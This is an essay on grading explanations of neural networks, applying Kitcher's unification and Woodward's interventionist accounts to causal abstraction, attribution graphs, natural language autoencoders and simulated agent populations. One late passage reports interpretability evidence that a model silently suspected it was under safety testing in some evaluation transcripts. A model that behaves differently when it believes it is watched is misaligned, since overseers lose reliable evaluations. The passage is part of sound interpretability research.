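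Gijsbers replies that if a test always involves Peter falling, the test can't be more probable than the fall. Schurz could say instead that we can easily imagine how a test might come about, but the same is true of a fall. Gijsbers concludes that we can explain a surprising event by an even more surprising one, and that some explanations make our beliefs less unified.

Something similar could happen with the bank's network. Suppose it refuses one applicant because a mistyped postcode triggers a quirk it learned from a single training example. The correct explanation needs its own argument pattern and covers only that decision, so a grader who only wanted fewer patterns would reject it.

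Sorin Bangu defended unificationism in 2017, although he thinks its usual form is flawed. He grants that looking for causes is the natural way to explain something, but philosophers have never agreed on what causation is, and unificationism offers a way to explain things without a theory of causation. He also points out that naming a cause answers one why-question but raises another about the cause itself, while unification leaves fewer questions open.

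He admits that this improves our understanding of the world as a whole but may do little for our understanding of any one event. To remedy this, he requires a more specific, "ontologically reductive" kind of unification. The usual example of a reduction is Maxwell's discovery that light is electromagnetic radiation, and Jones regards such identifications as the most thorough unifications of their type. The requirement would probably exclude deriving a pole's height from its shadow, since the height isn't really a fact about shadows. It is less clear how the requirement could favour one direction of derivation for the rolling ball, because both derivations are about the same ball.

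Another option is to treat causal and unifying explanations as complementary, as Wesley Salmon (1990) suggested in *Scientific Explanation: Causation and Unification*. When a plane speeds up for take-off, a helium balloon in the cabin moves forwards. The causal explanation is that the rear wall pushes on the air, which raises the pressure at the back and drives the balloon towards the front. The unifying explanation uses Einstein's principle that acceleration is equivalent to gravity. The balloon moves forwards for the same reason that it rises from the ground. Salmon thinks both explanations are good. If he is right, a grader could report a pattern count and check the causes separately.

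### Changing one thing at a time

James Woodward's account of explanation offers a way to check whether a derivation follows causes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt it in their work on neural networks, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On this view, explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it. A good explanation lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different and, at least in principle, how to control the outcome. We test an explanation by intervening, which means changing one thing directly and seeing what else changes.

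With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. If we cut 2 metres off the pole, the shadow shrinks to 8 metres. If we shine a lamp on the last 2 metres of the shadow, the shadow also shrinks to 8 metres, but the pole stays 10 metres tall, so the shadow's length does not explain the pole's height. The Rotary explanation fails too, because a man with thick hair can join the club and keep his hair. And if we push the ball along its track at noon, we change where it will be later but not where it was before.

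Woodward's test has the drawback of assuming causation, whereas Kitcher hoped to derive causes from unification. In the ball example, Newton's laws would let us adjust the ball's past to fit its new position, but we don't, because we assume that an intervention affects only what comes after it.

This matters a good deal to a philosopher who wants to know what causation is, but less to someone studying a neural network, who can simply carry out the intervention and look at the result. Geiger and colleagues point out that computing power is the only limit on what researchers can observe and change inside a network.

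### A surrogate that reads the wrong entry

Suppose the bank's network refuses people mainly for three reasons: a low income, high debts, or a missed payment in the past year. The application form also asks whether the applicant has a gold credit card, but the answer doesn't affect the network's decision. The card company uses a copy of the same network and has assessed the same 1,000 people on the same information. The people with gold cards are therefore exactly the people whose loans the bank approves.

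One analyst fits a surrogate that applies a single test, approving the loan if the applicant has a gold card and refusing it otherwise. Another analyst traces the network's calculations and finds the three real tests but misses a few rarer quirks.

Both analysts then try two experiments. First, they reverse the gold-card entry on all 1,000 forms, and the network's decisions stay the same. Next, they add a missed payment to 500 of the original forms that the network approved, and it now refuses 480 of them.

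| | Gold-card rule | Three real tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns (one for each route to a decision) | 2 | 4 |
| Original decisions matched, out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Matched after reversing the card entries, out of 1,000 | 0 | 960 |
| Matched after adding missed payments, out of 500 | 20 | 480 |

On the original decisions, the gold-card rule has half as many patterns, better coverage, and equally strict limits on which decision each form allows. A grader who looked only at those decisions would have to prefer it. But the rule gets every form wrong in one experiment and nearly every form wrong in the other, because the card and the decision only share a cause, as do the barometer and the storm in Friedman's example.

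A defender of Kitcher could object that the experimental results are facts too, and belong in K with the rest of our beliefs. Once we include them, the gold-card rule loses its lead in coverage. That seems right, and it is probably the best way to fit Woodward's test into Kitcher's account. But the grader then has to run the experiments before counting any patterns, because otherwise the count favours the wrong explanation.

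### Swapping values inside a network

Changing the form shows which entries matter, but not how the network combines them. To test the steps between the entries and the output, researchers change the network's activations. The theory behind this is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

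Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a circuit that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm compares the first input with the second and the third with the fourth. It outputs 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise.

A small network based on theirs can do the same task. Its first layer has four neurons, which compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). If p is the sum of the first two and q is the sum of the last two, the rest of the network computes

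|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)

and answers 1 if this is zero or less, and 0 if it is more.

We match the algorithm's first comparison to the first two neurons and its second comparison to the other two. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions isn't enough to show where a network represents each variable. The stricter, *constructive* version of causal abstraction therefore gives every variable its own group of neurons.

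An *interchange intervention* replaces a value from one run with the value from another. We can test the match for the first comparison like this:

1. Choose a base input, such as 1, 1, 0, 0, and a source input, such as 1, 0, 0, 0.
2. Run the algorithm on the source. The first comparison gives "different".
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but replace its first comparison with "different". The second comparison gives "same", so the output is 0. Without the swap it would be 1.
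4. Run the network on the source and record the first two neurons, which are 1 and 0.
5. Run the network on the base, where all four neurons would be 0, but set the first two to 1 and 0. Now p is 1 and q is 0, so the result is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the network answers 0.
6. Compare the two outputs. Here they agree.

The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the outputs agree. Each comparison has 256 pairs of base and source inputs, and this network passes the test on all of them.

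A rival algorithm could compare the first input with the third and the second with the fourth. Both algorithms give the same output for each of the sixteen input combinations, because they output 1 exactly when the number of ones is even. Kitcher's criteria don't favour either algorithm, because both have the same number of patterns and are equally stringent. But the combinations 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both leave all four neurons at zero, while the rival's first comparison gives "same" for one and "different" for the other. Nothing in that layer can represent this comparison, so the rival fails the causal check.

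### Maps that can match any algorithm

In trained networks, a variable rarely sits in a single neuron and may be spread over a whole layer. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of the same length without losing information. They swap entries in the new list and convert it back into activations. *Distributed alignment search* finds the map by training. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, training keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts the alignment so that the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

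This raises the question of how flexible the map may be. Sutter and colleagues proved that if there is no limit, any algorithm that does the task is a causal abstraction of any network that does it, given some fairly mild assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- The network solves the task.
- It has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
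- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- No layer loses any information about the input.

The small network above doesn't satisfy the last assumption, which is why the rival algorithm could fail. When the assumption holds, the activations identify the input, so a flexible enough map can use them to look up what the algorithm would output after each swap. The map can then set the swapped activations to produce that output, in effect running the algorithm itself and leaving the network only to output the result.

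Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps in practice. Their first task was a harder version of the one above, with four groups of four numbers instead of four single digits. They trained small three-layer networks that did it almost perfectly, then compared three types of map. The first only picks out individual neurons, the second is linear and can rotate the list of activations, and the third is a non-linear neural network with up to ten layers.

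With linear maps, the algorithm that makes both comparisons matched the early layers much better than the third layer, and this difference seemed to show where the network made its comparisons. The difference disappeared with the most flexible maps, which matched the algorithm to every layer almost perfectly. The maps even reached more than 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. One algorithm stayed at about 50% with every type of map, probably because the maps were still too small. So the theorem doesn't mean that a map is always easy to find.

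The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The algorithm's one inner variable records the order of the names.

The non-linear maps could align the algorithm even with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. They also reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

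### Restricting the maps

Sutter and colleagues don't think one restriction suits every case. If researchers have reason to believe that a network stores the relevant information linearly, they can allow only linear maps. Otherwise, they may have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Earlier researchers faced the same choice with probes, and some used description length to make it.

Researchers can also test the map on data it wasn't trained on. When Sutter's team trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorised the training names. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction offer the best way to approach questions about which mappings to allow.

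If an alignment map can use any function of the activations to stand for a variable, any algorithm fits. Kitcher's stringency requirement addresses a similar problem with the pattern "God willed that p", where any sentence can replace p. Allowing only linear maps restricts which algorithms fit, much as tighter filling instructions restrict which sentences can replace p.

An algorithm can be perfectly stringent, with every step fixed, and still fit a network that has learned nothing. A grader therefore has to restrict both the argument pattern and the ways of mapping it onto the network. Kitcher gives no rule for restricting the mapping, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

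Kitcher's test of loosening a pattern's filling instructions suggests a useful check, which is to run the same search for a map on a copy of the network with random weights. If the algorithm scores 100% on the trained network and 80% on the random one, most of the score comes from the map.

### When a linear map is too generous

Even linear maps can seem to find things that aren't there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start *Parasite Features* with a thought experiment. Suppose a language model correctly writes "the man is" and "the men are". We add a neuron that records whether the subject is male (−1) or female (+1) but connects to nothing later in the network. The model behaves exactly as before.

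Now suppose a number s controls the verb, which is singular if s is negative and plural if s is positive. Let g be the value of the useless neuron. A linear map can rewrite the pair (g, s) as (g, s − g). For a sentence about a man, g and s are both −1, so the new pair is (−1, 0). If we swap in the first entry from a sentence about a woman, we get (1, 0). Converting this back gives g = 1 and s = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", although the neuron that records gender does nothing.

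Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found one in a real model, Pythia-1B, without adding a neuron. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation let the subject's gender control the verb's number.

The same thing happened with a theory that people take seriously, unlike that account of English grammar. When we add 27 and 64, the 7 and the 4 make 11, so we carry a one. Llama3.1-8B gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, and it might use the same method. The researchers found a map that seemed to locate the carried one. Swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. In the best layer, swaps like this usually had the predicted effect.

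They then deleted the two dimensions they had found with the map. If the model needed these dimensions to carry, its accuracy at addition should have dropped sharply. It fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. With the same method, they could also make the supposed carry shift answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense as arithmetic.

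The deletion test isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and the model might still represent the carry in some non-linear way. But the geometry supports the same conclusion. For both parasites, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. For subject-verb agreement, which the model studied really does compute, the two directions could line up.

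## Grading current explanations of language models

Researchers have worked out the mechanisms of some small networks almost completely. Commercial language models are far larger, and current explanations of their behaviour include diagrams of the features that led to a word, English paragraphs about a model's internal state, and simulated societies in which every member is a language model.

A pattern count depends on how we write the patterns, so we will count each explanation in two ways. Counting *by procedure* treats everything one procedure produces as a single pattern and puts whatever differs between cases into the fillings, as Kitcher does with Dalton's atomic weights. Counting *by mechanism* adds a pattern for each mechanism that someone has to describe separately, like the special laws in a theory-net. Both seem fair, so we should put little trust in a ranking that holds under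 only one of them.

### A more readable copy

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token. The MLP neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced these neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a learned model whose features are easier to label. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs from that layer onwards. The transcoder is trained to match the real outputs with few active features. The original model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers is called a *replacement model*, and it is a surrogate for the original.

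The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had ten million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, which were fairly hard because the researchers left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a much smaller language model and its replacement model, measured on the study's own prompts. A match rate therefore means little unless the prompts are listed with it.

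To study a single prompt, Ameisen's team builds a *local* replacement model. It copies the original model's attention on that prompt and adds back the transcoder's errors at each layer, so its output matches the original's exactly. This match shouldn't count as coverage, because the corrections come from running the original on the same prompt. In Kitcher's terms, the corrections are premises, and every prompt needs a new set.

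Much of the derivation can depend on these corrections. In one representative case, features carried 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output, and error terms carried the rest. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 80% for two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

### One graph for each prompt

An *attribution graph* shows how the active features of a local replacement model affect one another and the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The Dallas features also raise that score directly.

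The researchers tested the longer route on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and switching on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is much better evidence for the longer route than a matching output would be.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Attention causes many of the failures. If a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended and the model picks option B, 1945, the graph traces the choice to a feature that responds to the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because that happens in the attention layers, which the graph takes as given.

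Counted by procedure, all the graphs share one pattern:

1. On prompt P, the active features are F, with strengths S, and the error terms are E.
2. Attention moves information between tokens according to A.
3. The input to each feature and each possible next token is the sum of the contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and errors.
4. Token T gets the highest score.

This pattern fits every prompt, but it isn't at all stringent, because E can make up any difference between the features' contributions and the real answer.

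If we count patterns by mechanism, each graph is a separate pattern, often with hundreds of nodes even after researchers prune the weaker ones. One graph per prompt may not be enough. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) drew two graphs for each prompt, one tracing the next token and one tracing a probe's score for a concept such as toxicity. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, deleting the features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the toxicity score by 60% and never changed the next token. Deleting the features that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but hardly affected the score.

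Researchers also group features with similar roles, and the grouped graphs suggest a more useful pattern:

1. The prompt asks for the capital of the state containing city C.
2. Features for C activate features for state S.
3. Features for S and for naming a capital together raise the score of K most.
4. The model answers K.

Dallas, Texas and Austin fill this pattern, and so do Oakland, California and Sacramento. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do the grouping and found a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. That is good evidence that the pattern is widespread, but proving that the model being explained needed the middle step in all 97 cases would take a swap like the one for Texas on each prompt.

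Grouping features also leaves out some of the model's calculation. In *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a similar automated study of capitals, the grouped features carried 53% of the influence on average.

### Do the same parts recur?

Thousands of graphs are more than a long list only if features recur across prompts. The best evidence that they do comes from addition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in astronomical tables, a column of costs, and academic citations.

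One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The text contains no plus sign, but the model has to do the same sum to predict the year. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The intervention confirms that a single mechanism covers several apparently unrelated phenomena, which is very close to what Kitcher meant by unification.

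The evidence from other tasks is more mixed. The team asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features that seemed to work across languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The team also wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", but found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders had more specialised features.

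A count of features therefore depends on a size the researchers choose, unlike the count of pieces in Bushnaq's decomposition of a model's weights. Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of reuse they found as a lower bound, because two features with different labels may belong to the same mechanism. Instead of features, *ADAG* (2026) draws its graphs with the model's own neurons and then clusters them automatically.

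Fewer steps may also make a graph less faithful. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produce a path with seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the idea of Copenhagen layer by layer, the graph describes a different process.

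Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs more generally by deleting features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in a graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect they observed. When they disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers. The graphs seem reliable for large effects over short distances but much less reliable for long chains.

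### Explainers that write sentences

In a *natural language autoencoder*, English text takes the place of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built these explainers for several Claude models. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on some text and record its activations at one layer for one token.
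2. Give them to a *verbaliser*, a full copy of the model, which writes a few short passages about them.
3. Give only those passages to a *reconstructor*, a copy that stops at the recorded layer, which tries to recover the activations.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error, and reward the verbaliser for passages that make the error small.

Before this, both copies train on summaries that another Claude model wrote. Without this training, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved, because the four steps don't require sentences to be readable or true.

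The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activations, and 1 if it recovers the original activations perfectly. The finished explainers reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four explainers that Anthropic had released for open models. They showed another language model only the explanation and asked it questions about the original text. That model classified features of the text, such as topic and tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. But the original text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the explanations' claims.

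Both results can hold because a false claim can carry useful information. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation included "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both names are wrong, but they show that the passage is about someone's real name, and they share some letters with the correct one. Lek's test may also be a little too strict, because a claim that the text doesn't support could still describe something the model expected to come next.

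Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though false claims on the right subject also helped reconstruction. They therefore recommend relying on themes that recur over several tokens rather than single details. The rate of false claims from their explainers stayed roughly flat during training. Lek's team retrained explainers for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

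Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies exactly one book but doesn't explain its plot.

Editing an explanation is a better test. Lindsey's team had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it starts the line. When the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" are already active at the line break. Fraser-Taliente's team found the word "rabbit" in explanations of Claude Opus 4.6 at the same point. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the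 rhyme changed as intended.

In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the answer, but deny that this shows the state is a *belief* about rewards, since it might only represent the instructions.

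A similar objection has been raised to a finding about safety tests. On seven evaluations, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the explanations suggested suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. The objection seems right, because the rate would also fall if the explanations reflected a state that only registers artificial-looking prompts. The experiment connects the explanations to something real but doesn't settle whether they describe it correctly.

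### A second unexplained model?

If we count patterns by procedure, an explainer uses the same argument pattern for every activation: the verbaliser writes Z about activation H, everything the verbaliser writes is true, so Z is true of H. The second premise is false; if it were true, this would be an impressive unification. If we weaken that premise to "the reconstructor can recover H from Z", it no longer follows that Z is true.

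The explainer is also larger than the model it explains. The verbaliser is a full copy of that model, and for most of the Claude explainers the reconstructor included the first two-thirds of the layers, so together they have roughly one and two-thirds times as many weights as the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser is a black box and might add conclusions that the activations don't contain.

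Activation oracles answer questions about activations instead of writing free descriptions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them on a wide range of tasks and found that they matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests. Oracles make it easier to ask about something specific, but a question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente's team found that rewording a question could change its own oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that a concept may be present in the activations even if the oracle can't put it into words.

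More training doesn't reliably improve the autoencoders either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that every ability they tested improved at first, but some later declined while reconstruction kept improving. They also cite a study in which explainers were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, which is a serious weakness by Woodward's standard.

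Explainers look much better as tools for finding explanations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples with the prompt translated into English but the response left in the original language.

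This gives a simple pattern: training included English prompts paired with responses in language L, and training makes a model imitate its examples, so the model sometimes answers English prompts in L. The pattern covers all five languages and doesn't mention the verbaliser. Retraining without the faulty examples would test it directly. In cases like this, we should grade the explanation that researchers found with the explainer's help.

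### Agents that agree on a name

A simulation can also explain how language models behave together. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied groups of language-model agents that had to coordinate on a name. A typical group has 24 agents. In each round, two agents meet and each picks a name from the same list. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains a record of its own recent rounds, but nothing about the group as a whole.

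The groups nevertheless settled on a shared name. With some pairs of names, the same one kept winning:

| Names available | Usual winner | Runs won, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Q and M | M | 40 |
| X and Y | X | 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 |

Ashery and colleagues count all four as collective biases. The last could easily be luck, since 40 fair coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 about 27% of the time. Chance can't explain the other three. They also found that a group can develop a strong bias even when its members show none individually, and that a committed minority can overturn a convention once the minority reaches a critical size. That size differed between language models.

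The simulation is one argument pattern if we count by procedure, with the language model, the names and the random pairings filled in for each case. For the Llama-3-70B agents, the premises include about 70 billion weights. If we count by mechanism instead, each pair of names needs its own pattern, because nobody has derived the preferences for M over Q and for Alice over Bob from anything they have in common.

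### The same convention on one page

A simple theory called the *naming game* derives some of these results without a language model. In its usual form, every agent keeps a list of possible names. When two agents meet, the speaker picks a name from its list. If the hearer has that name too, both delete all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it to its list.

Suppose there are two names, A and B. Let a be the share of agents with only A on their lists, b the share with only B, and c the share with both. In a large group, averaging over all possible meetings gives

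rate of change of a = −ab + c² + ac

rate of change of b = −ab + c² + bc

The term ab covers meetings in which an agent hears the name it doesn't have. The other terms cover agents with both names settling on one, or going back to both. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

rate of change of (a − b) = c(a − b)

One name gets ahead by chance. Its lead then grows for as long as some agents have both names, and the group ends up with a single convention.

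The theory also predicts a tipping point. Suppose everyone has settled on B, and a share p of the group switches to A and never changes again. This adds 1.5pc to the first equation and subtracts pb from the second. B can then remain the convention only if p is below about 9.8%. The majority for B collapses just above that level, even though roughly 65% of the whole group still has only B just below it.

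These derivations hold for anything that follows the rule, whether person or program, so they have a wide range of strict invariance. But language models don't keep lists and delete names from them, so the theory has a false premise when used to explain Ashery's groups.

A looser premise would be easier to defend. Let F(x) be the chance that an agent picks A when a share x of the group is picking A. An even split is unstable if F rises faster than x at x = 1/2. For example, if each agent follows the majority of its last three partners, then F(x) = 3x² − 2x³. If 55% of the group picks A, the share rises to about 57%, then 61%, and so on until everyone picks A.

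Researchers could measure F by giving a language model invented histories and recording its choices. The premise wouldn't be circular, because they could check it without first observing a group of such models. If F is above one half at an even split, it also explains a bias towards A. An agent with no initial preference might still react differently to successes with A than to successes with B, which would explain how an apparently unbiased group becomes biased.

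F would still be a measured curve, with a different shape for each language model and pair of names, and only the language model's weights could explain that shape. In its simple form, the theory also gives each name an equal chance, so the probability that the same name would become the convention in all 40 runs is about one in 550 billion. The theory therefore explains why a convention forms but not why it is M.

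### The grades side by side

The table treats the grouped graphs separately from the full ones, because they give very different counts.

| Explanation | Coverage | Patterns by procedure | Patterns by mechanism | Stringency | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attribution graphs | Any prompt once error terms are added; satisfying insight for about a quarter | 1 | At least one for each prompt | Low, because errors can absorb any mismatch | Good over short distances, weaker over long chains |
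| Grouped graphs | Families of similar prompts, such as questions about capitals | One for each family | One for each family, plus shortcuts | Fairly high | Strong where researchers have swapped the middle step |
| Natural language autoencoders | Any text, but one layer and one token at a time | 1 | One for each explanation | Low, because false sentences can score well | Edits worked about half the time in the rhyme test |
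| Simulated agents | Every run, including which name wins | 1 | One for each language model and pair of names | High if the weights are fixed, low if they are open | Direct experiments on the group, little on why agents choose as they do |
| Naming-game theory | Why a convention forms and how a minority can overturn it | 1 | 1 | High | Depends on whether real agents follow the rule or a similar curve |

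Most comparisons between rows mean little because the explanations have different targets. An account of why a model answered "Austin" isn't an alternative to an account of why 24 agents chose M. When two explanations share a target, we can check whether changing the count changes their ranking.

The naming game ranks above the simulation as an explanation of why conventions form, provided that we can defend its premise about the agents. If we count patterns by procedure, each has one, and the naming game's is more stringent than a simulation pattern that accepts any language model. If we count by mechanism, the naming game still has one pattern but the simulation has many. Each of those many patterns is extremely stringent because the model's weights are fixed, so the naming game isn't better on every criterion, but almost any sensible way of balancing number against stringency would still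 favour it. If we also want to explain which name wins, the simulation covers something that the naming game doesn't, and neither way of counting clearly favours one over the other.

Whether full or grouped graphs rank higher depends on whether we count patterns by procedure or by mechanism. Suppose we want to explain the answers to 100 questions about capitals and three about opposites. If we count by procedure, the full graphs need one pattern and the grouped graphs need two. If we count by mechanism, the full graphs need at least 103, and the grouped graphs need two plus a few for shortcuts. Each kind of graph needs fewer patterns under one of the counts, so neither result shows that one kind explains more than the other.

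Attribution graphs and autoencoders come closest to a direct comparison in their explanations of the rabbit couplet, although the teams studied different Claude models. Counting patterns doesn't rank one above the other, since each method has one pattern if we count procedures and one per case if we count mechanisms. The graph gives the better explanation because it traces a path from the sound of "grab it" through candidate rhymes to the choice of "rabbit", and the researchers provided causal evidence by changing steps along that path. The autoencoder's text only identifies the planned word.
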